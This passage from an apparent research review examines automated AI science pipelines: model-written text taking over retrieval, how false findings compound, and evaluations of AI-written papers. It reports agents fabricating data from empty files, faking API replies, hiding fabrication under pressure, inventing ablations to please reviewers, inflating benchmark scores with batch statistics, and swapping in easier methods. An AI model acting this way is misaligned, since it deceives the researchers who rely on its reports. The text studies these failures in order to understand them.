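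These controls don't cover every difference between the articles and the original documents. The model had written each article from those documents, most of which were still in the prompt beside it, so the article summarized the documents around it and already gave the kind of answer the model was likely to give again. A person might well cite such a summary too. Druck and Smith acknowledge that they can't tell whether the content or the style made the difference, and they haven't yet tested whether a model cites another model's articles just as often.

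Other studies suggest that the content matters more. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models chose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same product, paper or film. Each model judged text by all five. For research abstracts, the models picked the model-written one 60.5% of the time if they had written it themselves and 61.5% if another model had. Over all three kinds of text, their own writing had an advantage of 1.9 points over other models' writing, with an interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so there may be no real advantage. The experiment could not have reliably detected one much smaller than about 3 points.

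Żatuchin applied the same analysis to a 2024 experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which models answered a question from one retrieved passage and one model-written passage. The models favoured passages they had written themselves by nearly 15 points more than passages by other models. But a passage that a model writes in answer to a question also contains the answer the model would give on its own, so the experiment can't separate a model's preference for its own prose from a preference for its own answer. Neither can Druck and Smith's.

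In *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2, both now long out of date, rewrote human passages without changing the facts, so only the style differed. When asked how suitable each passage was for answering a question, GPT-3.5 showed no significant preference for its own version, though LLaMA-2 did.

However, *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found that model judges were more likely to favour their own wrong answers if they could recognise them as theirs (a correlation of 0.63). A judge might recognise its own answer by style or by content.

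If content is the main cause, rewording a paper before storing it wouldn't help much, and using a different model for the next paper would help only if that model produced different ideas. Similarly, Druck and Smith point out that a filter for AI-generated text would let through an article if a person took its substance from a chatbot and wrote it up in their own words.

### From web questions to research papers

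Entity questions account for about three-quarters of Druck and Smith's simulations, and most of the rest asked for advice. They left out factual questions because responses should agree when there is one correct answer. They also added no new human writing during a simulation, whereas people keep publishing papers while a real pipeline runs, which would presumably slow the collapse. Druck and Smith work for Graphite, a marketing firm, which may explain their choice of questions, since marketers care a great deal about which brands a chatbot names. Their affiliation isn't a reason to dismiss the results, and the raw data is public.

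*Science Utopia?* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated more than 40,000 researchers who submit, review and cite papers. It deliberately used real papers so that unreliable generated ones would not dominate the outcome. This was sensible for studying careers and funding, but it means the simulation can't show what happens when a pipeline retrieves papers it wrote.

A research pipeline might collapse more slowly than a chatbot, since it usually has instructions to propose something new, and an experiment can contradict the papers it retrieved. But it might collapse faster because it can retrieve more of its own writing. On AgentRxiv, the pipeline's own papers made up half of each literature review, a larger share than the single article that was enough to collapse nearly a quarter of the entity questions. A fair test would compare how often conjectures recur with and without feedback.

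### Questions with a correct answer

Two earlier simulations used factual questions, so they could measure accuracy as well as variety. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spiral of Silence*, started with a corpus of human-written text and 200 questions from each of four standard sets. Five language models first answered every question without retrieval, and the team added these answers to the corpus. The models then answered again using documents retrieved from the corpus, and the team added those answers too.

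Search engines ranked the model-written documents highly from the start. When each question had five such documents, they took between 65% and 86% of the top five places in the three search methods that used only embeddings, and between 20% and 58% in BM25, which matches keywords. After ten rounds, human-written text made up less than 10% of the top 50 results on all four question sets.

Retrieval accuracy fell by 21.4% on one question set and 19.4% on another between the first round and the last. Retrieval accuracy is the share of questions for which at least one of the top five documents contained the correct answer. The accuracy of the models' answers stayed roughly the same.

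Accuracy stayed steady because the retrieval losses occurred on questions the models were already getting wrong. On those questions, each round added more documents with the wrong answer and pushed down the human-written ones with the right answer. On questions the models got right, they added more correct documents, so losing the human-written ones didn't affect the score. By the end, fewer than 1% of the questions switched between right and wrong from one round to the next. Steady accuracy can therefore hide a serious problem, because a model that could have used the right document no longer finds it.

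Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, found a similar shift with newer models. For each of 1,000 questions, they gradually added 20 model-written articles to ten web pages. Once all 20 were added, model-written text made up 67% of the documents but about 80% of the top ten results. When a language model ranked the results, answer accuracy rose from 68% to 70%. The model had written the articles from the web pages, and 67% of the articles were correct compared with 52% of the pages, which helps explain the rise.

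Another test used articles in which a model had replaced names and numbers with plausible false ones. These articles took 19% of the top ten places under keyword search, but almost none when a language model did the ranking. However, the questions came from a well-known public set, so the ranking model's training data may have included many of the answers. The model would have more trouble filtering out a false result from an experiment too recent to be in that data.

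Garetto and colleagues modelled such new topics mathematically. In their model, several answers to a new question circulate on the web, in search engines and in a language model. Each answer c has a quality q꜀, and the qualities add up to 1. When an answer is about to enter one of these places, it gets in with probability

r꜀ = (q꜀ + C) / [(q₁ + C) + (q₂ + C) + …]

where C measures how poorly the system judges quality. Suppose a bad answer has quality 0.1 and two good ones have 0.4 and 0.5. If C is 0, the bad answer gets in 10% of the time and the best one 50% of the time. If C is 1, the figures are 1.1/4, or 27.5%, and 1.5/4, or 37.5%, so the checks barely distinguish between them. Garetto and colleagues conclude that generated answers can spread faster than people can verify them. That depends on the rates they assume, but their data from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites,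 does show that good answers to hard questions take a long time to appear.

### Publication bias and ego depletion

A pipeline can also inherit errors from human researchers. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, argues that the main problem is publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish positive results rather than null results, in which a study finds no effect. A pipeline can't retrieve a failed experiment that nobody wrote up. In one study of social scientists that Chauhan cites, strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null ones.

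Chauhan measures the problem by the null result gap, the share of published hypotheses reported as successful minus the share that are true. For psychology, the estimate is 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. The 0.36 comes from a project that repeated 100 psychology studies and replicated the results of about 36. A true effect can fail to replicate by chance, so the real gap may be smaller.

The main example is ego depletion, the idea that self-control draws on a limited supply that runs down with use. Many early experiments supported it, but a large preregistered study across many laboratories found little evidence for it. If someone asks a pipeline in 2026 for ways to improve self-control and the search returns only the early papers, the model will find a coherent body of positive results and may well propose a new treatment based on them. A model reviewer could then approve the proposal because it is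 new, useful and well supported by citations. The citations would all be real, but the proposal would rest on an effect that a much better study failed to find.

Retraction doesn't reliably prevent this either. Chauhan describes a test in which GPT-4o mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 papers that journals had retracted or that had raised similar concerns. None of the reports mentioned the retractions or concerns.

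Chauhan also argues that a pipeline makes the bias worse, because the search favours positive papers, the model writes them up too confidently and the reviewer rewards confidence. Multiplying a factor for each stage gives an index of 1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 = 2.18, and a second version of the index, also multiplied by the gap, comes to 1.22. The direction is plausible, but the factors are assumptions based loosely on other kinds of studies, and neither number was measured on a real pipeline.

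### How inherited errors add up

We can estimate the effect of false findings more directly with a calculation that follows John Ioannidis's 2005 paper on why most published findings are false. Suppose that 10% of the hypotheses researchers test are true. Suppose also that a test detects a true effect 80% of the time (its power) and reports an effect that isn't there 5% of the time (its false-positive rate). Out of 1,000 hypotheses, 100 are true and give 80 positive results, while 900 are false and give 45. If the corpus contains only positive results, the share that are true is

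80 / (80 + 45) = 64%

If a conjecture depends on three independent findings from this corpus, the chance that all three are true is 0.64³, or 26%. Even if the model reads all three papers correctly and reasons from them without error, its conjecture will have at least one false premise about three times out of four.

If a check removes 80% of the false positives before papers enter the corpus, 9 of the 45 remain, and the share of true findings rises to 80/89, or 90%. The chance that all three are true is then 73%. Real checks also reject some true findings, which the third row of the table allows for. The AI Scientist's reviewer accepted 83% of the papers that human reviewers had accepted and 45% of those they had rejected. The last row applies these rates to true and false findings, which is probably generous, since the reviewer reads only the text.

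| Check on positive findings | Share that are true | Three premises all true | Nine premises all true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 26% | 2% |
| Removes 80% of false findings | 90% | 73% | 38% |
| Removes 80% of false and 20% of true findings | 88% | 67% | 31% |
| Accepts 45% of false and 83% of true findings | 77% | 45% | 9% |

The last column applies when a pipeline's papers return to the corpus. If each paper depends on three findings, a later paper that builds on three such papers depends on nine. Without a check, the chance that all nine are true is about 2%, even if the pipeline adds no errors. This is a worst case in one respect, because a conjecture can be true even if one of its premises is false.

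The calculation also assumes that the findings are independent. If three laboratories separately test the same hypothesis and all get positive results, the probability that it is true rises from 64% after the first result to 97% after the second and 99.8% after the third. If the second and third papers only repeat the first, the probability stays at 64%. Chauhan calls one version of this replication laundering, in which one system cites another's claim and the claim later returns as if somebody had confirmed it. According to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), fabricated references can also start to look established once later papers repeat them. A pipeline that counts supporting papers without tracing their sources would give repeated claims the same weight as independent results.

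A missing null result has a similar effect. With the same power and false-positive rate, one positive result followed by one failed replication leaves the hypothesis with a 27% chance of being true. If nobody published the failure, or the search didn't return it, the pipeline's estimate would still be 64%.

A pipeline can recover much of this loss if it runs a sound test of its own. Suppose a conjecture is true only if its three premises are, which gives it a 26% chance of being true before the test. A positive result from a test with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate raises that chance to 85%. But if faulty code or invented numbers increase the false-positive rate to 30%, a positive result raises the chance to only 49%.

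## Results that were never obtained, in Jr. AI Scientist, SciIntegrity-Bench and four autonomous attempts

A pipeline's own tests can correct inherited errors only if the results in its papers are real, and often they are not. The paper on Jr. AI Scientist, a University of Tokyo system, describes how invented results and overclaims got into the system's papers.

### One baseline paper at a time

*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that imitates a new research student. A person gives it one published paper, the baseline, with its source text and code. A language model lists the paper's limitations, proposes an improvement and searches Semantic Scholar for similar work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then builds the improvement into the original code. The system makes up to 50 attempts to beat the baseline's score and stops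 at the first success. It then runs ablations, and Claude Code writes the paper.

As on AgentRxiv, a system that keeps trying can succeed by luck. If each useless change had a 50% chance of scoring above the baseline, at least one of five would do so 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). Miyai and colleagues acknowledge that some of the system's improvements may have been luck.

Jr. AI Scientist used three baseline papers, with permission from their original authors. Two were about recognising images outside the classes a model knows, and one about detecting whether a text was in a language model's training data. The system wrote six papers from each baseline, and a researcher who knew the baseline well chose the best of the six after reading the papers, results and code. DeepReviewer, an AI reviewer, then rated the papers from 1 to 10, along with public papers from other automated systems.

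| System | Papers | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, version 2 | 3 | 2.75 |
| AI-Researcher | 7 | 3.25 |
| The AI Scientist, version 1 | 10 | 3.30 |
| CycleResearcher | 6 | 3.92 |
| Zochi | 2 | 4.50 |
| Jr. AI Scientist, all papers | 18 | 5.30 |
| Jr. AI Scientist, chosen papers | 3 | 5.75 |

The average rating of 5.30 better reflects what the system usually writes, but the ratings are a poor guide to whether a paper is true. For one baseline, the chosen paper scored 6, while two others scored 6.25 and 6.50. Miyai and colleagues found more invented numbers and claims in those two than in the chosen paper, so selecting the highest-scoring paper would have meant selecting a less truthful one.

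They also compared the three chosen papers with the code and results. None cited a work that doesn't exist or used an invalid method. But some citations were irrelevant, and one paper described a step that the code included only as an option and never used. Two papers reported findings that their figures don't show.

Two of the papers also described auxiliary experiments that were never run, although the writing agent was explicitly told not to include such results. The descriptions take up two lines in one paper and six in the other.

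Miyai and colleagues found that invented results like these often appear in ablations and analysis rather than in the main results, where even a human reviewer could easily miss them. One reason is that the writing agent gets the main results in a summary file, so it has a real number to copy. The inventions are easy to miss because readers check first whether the new method beat the old one, and once they accept that it did, they have less reason to question the explanation of why. An invented ablation can still do a lot of harm in a feedback loop, because a later paper is likely to reuse the part of the method that appeared to make the difference.

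### The risk report

The risk report covers problems from all of development, including many that never reached the three chosen papers. The first is how many ideas must be tried to find one that works. Miyai and colleagues tried about ten for each baseline. People rejected some, others failed to beat the baseline, and one succeeded. Someone who reads only the paper about the successful idea learns little about the others.

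Second, the coding agent sometimes raised the score in invalid ways. In one of the image tasks, the standard code tests familiar and unfamiliar images in separate batches. The agent repeatedly wrote methods that adjusted each image's score using statistics from its batch, which reveal whether the image is familiar.

Suppose a higher score means less familiar, and two familiar images score 0.3 and 0.6 while two unfamiliar ones score 0.5 and 0.8 (all invented figures). The scores overlap, so no cut-off separates the two kinds. Now suppose the method averages each score with the mean of its batch:

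| Images | Original scores | Batch mean | New scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.3, 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.375, 0.525 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.5, 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.575, 0.725 |

Every unfamiliar image now scores above every familiar one, and the method looks perfect. If all four images were in one batch, with a mean of 0.55, the familiar images would score 0.425 and 0.575 and the unfamiliar ones 0.525 and 0.675, so the scores would overlap again. An instruction not to invent results doesn't prevent this mistake, because the program did produce the number. Miyai and colleagues say an expert in the field would recognise the mistake immediately, and they expect such mistakes to persist as coding agents improve.

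The other risks come from writing and review:

- **Feedback.** When a model reviewer commented that a paper needed more ablations, the writing agent often invented some, and the paper's review score went up.
- **Citations in the wrong place.** The agent knew newly added papers only from summaries of their abstracts, so it sometimes cited them for things they don't discuss.
- **Interpretation.** When a method did better in a table, the agent wrote plausible but groundless explanations. It also exaggerated what the figures showed.
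- **Invented references.** During revision, the agent sometimes changed authors' names in the bibliography or added papers that don't exist. The developers largely stopped this by having it fetch every new reference from Semantic Scholar.
- **Review.** As on AgentRxiv, the model reviewers never saw the experimental results, so they couldn't tell which ablations were invented.

To try to stop the agent from inventing results after feedback, the developers added the instruction "DO NOT INVENT DATA OR RESULTS" and gave it a structured summary of every experiment, with its settings and results. The summary was particularly important, because even with the instruction, the agent tended to invent results when it had too little correct information about what had been run.

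Other instructions in the published prompts encourage overclaiming. The feedback prompt calls for ways to make claims more compelling "instead of flagging claims as overstated". If a reviewer requests an experiment that doesn't exist, the revision prompt instructs the agent to first present its absence as a strength or a deliberate choice, and to admit the gap only as a last resort. The general instructions also rule out a limitations section. But the same prompts include instructions to report negative results truthfully and check every claim against the data. Nobody ran the system without the more promotional instructions, so their effect is unknown.

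### Tasks that can't be finished honestly

Miyai and colleagues didn't count how often their system invented something. Yang, Liu and Xu (2026) measured this behaviour directly in *SciIntegrity-Bench*, a set of 33 research tasks that each contain a trap. In one, an agent has to analyse sensor readings from industrial machines and recommend maintenance, but the data file contains only nine column headings. The task description doesn't mention that the readings are missing.

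The agent can run code and read and write files. It ends the task by calling "done", which works only if a report exists, or "quit", with a reason. Its instructions forbid it from stopping because of errors, missing data or uncertainty and describe quitting as a project failure, so honest reporting conflicts with them.

The tasks cover 11 kinds of misconduct, with three tasks from different fields for each. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3.5, GLM-5 and Kimi 2.5 in 231 runs. They labelled a run "Fail" if it involved misconduct and "Flawed" if the work was unsound or incomplete without misconduct. They labelled 36 runs (15.6%) Fail, and 34.2% of runs either Fail or Flawed.

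| Kind of misconduct | Fail | Fail or Flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a stated constraint, such as which tool to use | 33.3% | 95.2% |
| Fabricating when data is missing | 33.3% | 80.9% |
| Inventing steps in a procedure | 23.8% | 61.9% |
| Treating a correlation as a cause | 19.0% | 52.3% |
| Ignoring anomalies, claiming too much certainty, or reporting totals that don't trace to the data (three kinds combined) | 17.5% | 25.4% |
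| Choosing easy benchmarks | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Silently simplifying the task | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Tuning on the test set, or reporting only favourable measures (two kinds combined) | 0% | 0% |

The article's introduction mentions Fail rates above 80%, but only the combined rates are that high. Claude failed one of the 33 tasks, GPT-5.2 two, DeepSeek three, Gemini five, Qwen six, GLM seven and Kimi twelve. The rates are rough because there were three tasks of each kind. The researchers also did the labelling themselves and didn't measure how well they agreed.

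Yang and colleagues attribute the low rates at the bottom of the table to models having learned the explicit rules of data science well. A simpler explanation is that an agent can finish most of those tasks honestly. It can report all the measures, tune on the validation data, or apply the formula in the task description. It can't finish a task honestly when a file is empty or the password for a required service is missing. The high rates therefore seem to depend on whether the task can be finished honestly as well as on which rules a model knows.

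These reports can be convincing. Given the empty file, Claude reported 2,400 rows of data, an average bearing temperature of 62.3°C and four named machines, and drew up a maintenance schedule. In another task, Qwen had no access key for the language-model service it was supposed to use, so it wrote a fake reply in the right format, with a message number and usage statistics, and analysed that.

In other cases the agent noticed the problem and carried on. A retailer in one task set each month's advertising budget as a fixed share of the previous month's sales, so high sales could cause high advertising spending as well as the reverse. Gemini noted in its code a possible way to deal with this, but used an ordinary regression and reported a return on advertising of about 1,099%. Kimi saw a sudden jump in a series of flame speeds, split the data there, and presented the jump as evidence of two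 combustion regimes without considering that it might be a measurement error.

Agents frequently acknowledged the limitations in one section but left the findings, tables and recommendations unchanged.

### What happened when the pressure was removed

Yang and colleagues then ran the three missing-data tasks again, three times per model, with and without the instructions to keep going.

| | With pressure | Without pressure |
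|---|---|---|
| Runs that made up data | 36 of 63 (57.1%) | 35 of 63 (55.6%) |
| Runs that made up data and hid it | 13 of 63 (20.6%) | 2 of 63 (3.2%) |

Without the pressure, agents made up data about as often but admitted it much more often. The evidence is a little weaker than 63 independent runs would provide, because the same model often behaves the same way on the same task. If we count each of the 21 combinations of model and task once, the agent hid made-up data at least once in seven of them under pressure and in two without it. All five combinations that changed did so in the same direction, which would happen about 6% of the time by chance.

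The abstract states that all seven models made up data in these tasks, but in the detailed results GPT-5.2 did so in none of its 18 repeat runs. Under pressure, no model made up data in the task that supplied a week of real electricity readings, which allowed a limited analysis. This again suggests that agents make up data mainly when they have nothing real to report.

Yang and colleagues conclude that models have a built-in bias towards completing tasks, because the rate of made-up data hardly changed when the instructions were removed. But some pressure remained. The software adds the tool descriptions to every system prompt, so "quit" apparently still counted as a project failure, and "done" still required a report. Some of the seemingly built-in bias may come from that set-up. GPT-5.2's results also show that not all language models have this tendency.

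### Four ideas and one finished paper

In those tests, the researchers planted the obstacle. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, describe what happened when agents ran into ordinary ones. Their pipeline used six agents on Gemini 2.5 Pro to propose ideas, plan and evaluate experiments, and outline papers, while Claude Code wrote the code and the papers. They started with more than 135 papers from leading conferences and generated ideas by combining two papers at a time. Model reviewers and the authors of the source papers then helped them choose four ideas:

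- agents that learn to cooperate with unfamiliar partners in the card game Hanabi;
- a planner that searches a tree of possible futures in an unpredictable environment;
- a model of an environment that learns to reproduce what a vision-language model perceives instead of exact pixels;
- a detector for jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its safety rules, based on how much its answers vary.

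The first of the four attempts failed while the agents were writing the code, and the next two failed at evaluation. Only the fourth became a paper, which was accepted at Agents4Science, a conference for papers written mainly by AI. That attempt mostly needed data analysis, so errors were easier to recover from.

Trehan and Chopra identify six recurring failures. The first is a bias towards defaults from training data. In the Hanabi project, the coding agent kept installing an outdated version of the game software despite instructions to use another. When an unrelated error occurred, the agent attributed it to the correct version and went back to the old one.

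They call the second "implementation drift", in which an agent replaces a difficult method with an easier one. After an hour, the tree-search planner had completed less than 1% of its training steps, and Claude Code replaced the tree search with actor–critic learning, a standard method. This left little of the original idea to test. The evaluation agent caught the change and called the project's name a misnomer. If it had missed the change, a paper could have presented the actor–critic results as results for the tree-search method.

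The third is loss of context over long tasks. The coding agent made up settings as it went along instead of using those in the plan, so it became unclear which conditions an experiment had used. When writing a paper, the agent relied on recent files and lost track of the original idea, and the draft read like a list of experiments.

The fourth, overexcitement, leads most directly to false claims. Agents reported success when the results had clearly failed, and described their papers as the "first ever" in a field. Trehan and Chopra trace some of this to evaluation agents that read the coding stage's reports instead of the raw logs, so an optimistic summary from one stage became the evidence for the next.

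The fifth is a lack of domain knowledge. Dreamer is a system that learns by acting in an environment, but the third project planned to train it on a fixed set of recordings. The code also passed it zeros in place of rewards. The baseline came out 95% below its published performance, but the agents went ahead with the comparison.

The last is poor scientific taste, meaning weak judgement about which experiments are useful. The agents tested the tree-search idea on a game that was too easy to show an advantage, because both the new method and the baseline avoided nearly every disaster. They also ran the test only once, with a single random start.

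The jailbreak project is partly a counterexample. When the detector failed, the revision agent changed the research question from whether it worked to why it didn't. The finished paper reports that the detector missed between 85% and 98% of the harmful prompts. But people had to point out the degenerate outputs, and they also toned down the draft's claims, so the published version's honesty is partly due to them.

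### Five kinds of false result

These cases involve different errors, and no single check will catch them all. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) separates fabrication from misattribution, in which a paper reports a number that a run produced but assigns it to the wrong experiment, measure or run. The cases above include three more kinds of error.

| Kind | Example | What the records contain |
|---|---|---|
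| Fabrication | Temperatures from an empty data file | No measurement behind the number |
| Misattribution | A spam filter's 4.1% error on the small set, reported for the large set (invented) | The number, under a different run |
| Substituted method | Tree search in the plan, actor–critic in the code | A real number for another method |
| Invalid test | A gain from batches that give away the answer | A real number from a faulty test |
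| Overclaim | A 1,099% return, inferred from a correlation | A real number that doesn't support the conclusion |

Searching the logs for each reported number would catch the fabrication but could easily miss the other four. Fabrication and mismatches still seem to be common. *Beyond fabrication* reports that another study, *Into the Unknown*, found 114 integrity failures and attributed most of them to work that agents claimed but never did, or to numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence.

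### Which causes the experiments isolate

Pressure to finish is the only cause that any of these three studies tested by removing it. Yang and colleagues' comparison supports the claim that this pressure makes agents hide made-up data, but it doesn't show why they make the data up.

Some evidence suggests that scoring drafts rewards false claims. Miyai and colleagues saw scores rise after the writing agent invented ablations, and two of their higher-scoring papers contained more invented results. Schmidgall and Moor suspected that scoring had the same effect in AgentRxiv. Neither team tested its pipeline without scoring, so we don't know how many invented results the scoring causes.

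The explanation that the writing model fabricates results because it doesn't know what was actually run has somewhat better support. Jr. AI Scientist reports that structured summaries reduced fabrication where an instruction alone had not, and that generating tables directly from ablation results with software significantly reduced copying errors. But it gives no before-and-after counts, and the developers were changing other parts of the system too. Beel and colleagues also found invented numbers when they tested The AI Scientist, but they didn't vary what the writing model knew.

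A closely related problem is lost context, where the agent doesn't read information that exists somewhere in the project. Trehan and Chopra observed this in four projects, each with its own problems, and they acknowledge that they ran no controlled comparisons and didn't count the failures. In their examples, lost context leads to inconsistent settings and a muddled paper. It could plausibly also lead to false results, since an agent that has lost a setting from its context may guess it.

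Yang et al. and Trehan and Chopra also blame training that rewards models for being agreeable and helpful. This is conjecture, because neither study compared models that differed only in their training.

### Whether newer models do better

Some newer agents seem to do much better, but agents differ greatly. MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark cited in *Beyond fabrication*, found fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases it inspected. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) compared three coding agents on whether their papers matched their actual results and whether their references existed.

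| Agent | Results that don't match the records | Fake references |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | 77% | 72% |
| Claude Code | 31% | 36% |
| Codex | 5% | 8% |

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, often presented its papers as pilot or feasibility studies, which reduced fabrication but also limited the evidence the papers offered. Claude Code's occasional fabrications tended to come after an experiment had failed, which fits the pattern in Yang and colleagues' tests.

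The most encouraging evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), in which agents worked on questions from two unpublished conference papers. The researchers read the agents' raw output and all their code, and found that the agents began with more marketable claims but dropped them in favour of negative results. Subordinate agents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the lead agent caught every case before the final draft. It had been specifically told to double-check their work, so the checking may explain the clean drafts as much as the newer model does.

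## How good the papers are, according to authors, reviewers and models

The agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* mostly reported their experiments accurately, but the researchers who knew the two research questions best rejected both papers. Conference reviewers and language models have also judged machine-written papers, and the three kinds of judge often disagree.

### The shadow evaluation

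Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues took the central question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question without seeing the paper. Each paper's authors then reviewed the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The team calls this a shadow evaluation. Its main advantage is that the judges have spent months on the same question, and the agent can't find their answer online.

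One question was whether researchers can describe and control a language model's personality as a set of separate traits by changing its weights. The other was how to detect when TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, becomes less accurate because new data differs too much from its examples.

Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for calls to the language model, further credit for graphics processors, and access to the web. People fixed a bug in the software, extended the deadline by a day (included in the six) and asked for a more readable rewrite. The original authors gave these scores:

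| | Personality paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

On this scale, an overall score of 4 is a borderline acceptance, 2 a rejection and 1 a strong rejection.

The TabPFN agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no internal signal would. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, agreed from his own experience that these signals don't work, but called the general conclusion "a huge leap". The other agent picked five traits by hand, such as formality and cheerfulness, trained the model on text typical of each trait, and then measured the trait mainly by counting typical words. David Africa, who reviewed that paper, pointed out that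 this could be circular, since the training teaches the model the same words that the measure counts.

The agents did the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing machines without help. The literature review impressed both reviewers, who said the first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. Africa also found it interesting that training a model on only the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more broadly. When a second experiment seemed to overturn the TabPFN agent's negative finding, the agent checked the statistics and found a serious error it had made.

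The agents started with their most ambitious hypothesis, tested it on small or artificial data, and dropped it at the first bad result, so they ended up with their weakest one. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never tried another, though the original deadline was more than 100 hours away. Both reran experiments and added checks, but neither started over. They finished with more than half of their language-model credit unspent.

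The agents' self-review helped less than it could have. Each agent could send its draft to a subagent that saw only the paper and a NeurIPS review form. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts, including that the traits were "hand-picked". But it mostly returned a "weak reject", while the experts were much harsher, and it listed serious faults beside trivial ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Africa observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded each one.

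These rejections don't show that the self-review could tell good papers from bad. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left for a proper test of the one it chose. It found a real dataset in which the data had shifted, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. But they judged that its experiments were again too small and that it made no novel contribution. They don't report a score from the original authors for this run.

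### What follows from two rejections

A model's results depend partly on its harness, the software that gives it tools, instructions and limits. In Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Nature* news story, Cong Lu, one of The AI Scientist's designers, objects that the agents had too few guardrails. He thinks a more restrictive harness, like The AI Scientist's, would easily solve some of the problems. Kapoor says the team tried to give the system a fair chance and is still improving the harness and testing better models.

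Lu is probably right about some of the failures. The instructions called for 48 hours of exploration before writing, but a subagent could waive the rule by judging the exploration sufficient. Software could enforce that minimum and the nine-page limit, which both papers exceeded by enough that NeurIPS would have rejected them unread. A tree search like The AI Scientist's would keep abandoned approaches available.

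It's less clear that a harness can supply the judgement needed to see that five hand-picked traits are weak evidence. After the pilot runs, the team had a newer model, Claude Fable 5, redesign the harness. The model made broad changes based on a single run and didn't fix the main problems. To test Lu's objection directly, the team could give the same questions to a system like his and have the same authors judge the output.

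Two papers are weak evidence of how often agents succeed. If an agent writes an acceptable paper with probability p, it fails twice in a row with probability (1 − p)². Before the experiment, twelve colleagues gave a median estimate of 30% for p, which would make two failures 49% likely. Even if p were 75%, two failures would happen about 6% of the time. The two failures are strong evidence only against the claim that agents succeed at such questions almost every time.

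The reviews are more informative than the count. Neither paper was close to the borderline, and the agents failed in similar ways on two unrelated questions and with two different models, so bad luck probably doesn't explain the particular weaknesses in the logs.

The judges weren't neutral, though. They knew that an agent had written the papers, they had already answered the questions in their own way, and they were co-authors of the evaluation. Africa wrote that the agent's paper missed the point of his own team's paper, in a side comment that he said he would leave out of a normal review. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. It published the reviews so that other experts can disagree, but no human team received the same question and six days for comparison.

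The agents also didn't have to choose a research question, so the test doesn't measure the selection stage in systems like Fujimura's. A pipeline that chooses its own question could pick one that suits its abilities, or a trivial one.

If judgement remains a human task, fast engineering helps less than it may seem. The team's essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* explains this with Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a job that don't get faster limit the speed of the whole. Suppose engineering takes half the time in a project (an invented share) and agents do it 100 times faster. The project then speeds up by a factor of

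1 / (0.5 + 0.5/100) = 1.98

### A conference with models as authors and reviewers

Agents4Science, held online in October 2025, gives a better idea of what a large set of machine-written papers looks like than two papers chosen by researchers can. Every paper needed a language model as its main author, and language models did most of the reviewing. Miyai and colleagues submitted work from Jr. AI Scientist to get feedback from those reviewers. The organisers describe the event's results in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025).

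| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Submitted | 315 |
| Complete | 253 |
| Average of at least 4 out of 6 from three model reviewers | 79 |
| Accepted after a human expert's review | 48 |

The human experts did not see the model reviews. The organisers then made the decisions using both.

| Model reviewer | Average score, 253 papers | Average distance from the expert's score, 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
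| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

All three models had the same instructions, which the organisers had tuned on past ICLR papers to match human scores. Yet Gemini's average score was nearly two points above GPT-5's, so a paper's chance of passing a fixed threshold would depend heavily on which model scored it.

The last column also suggests that the experts rated the 79 papers much lower than the models did. If Gemini always gave the higher score, the experts' average was at most 6 − 2.73 = 3.27, while the models' average for each paper was at least 4. A gap like this is likely whenever models choose the papers, for the same reason that the best-scoring conjecture disappoints.

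No human expert reviewed the 174 complete papers that the models turned down, so we don't know how many good ones they missed.

The model reviewers were useful for finding contradictions within a paper. One flagged that the text gave an R² of 0.0148 while a table gave 0.005. They could also be far too generous. Gemini's review called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had left experiments unfinished or shown only the positive results.

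A separate check searched the web for every reference. It found no match for at least one reference in about 56% of the complete submissions. Some of the unmatched references may be real but obscure. Still, the check needs no scientific judgement, and a pipeline could run it on every draft.

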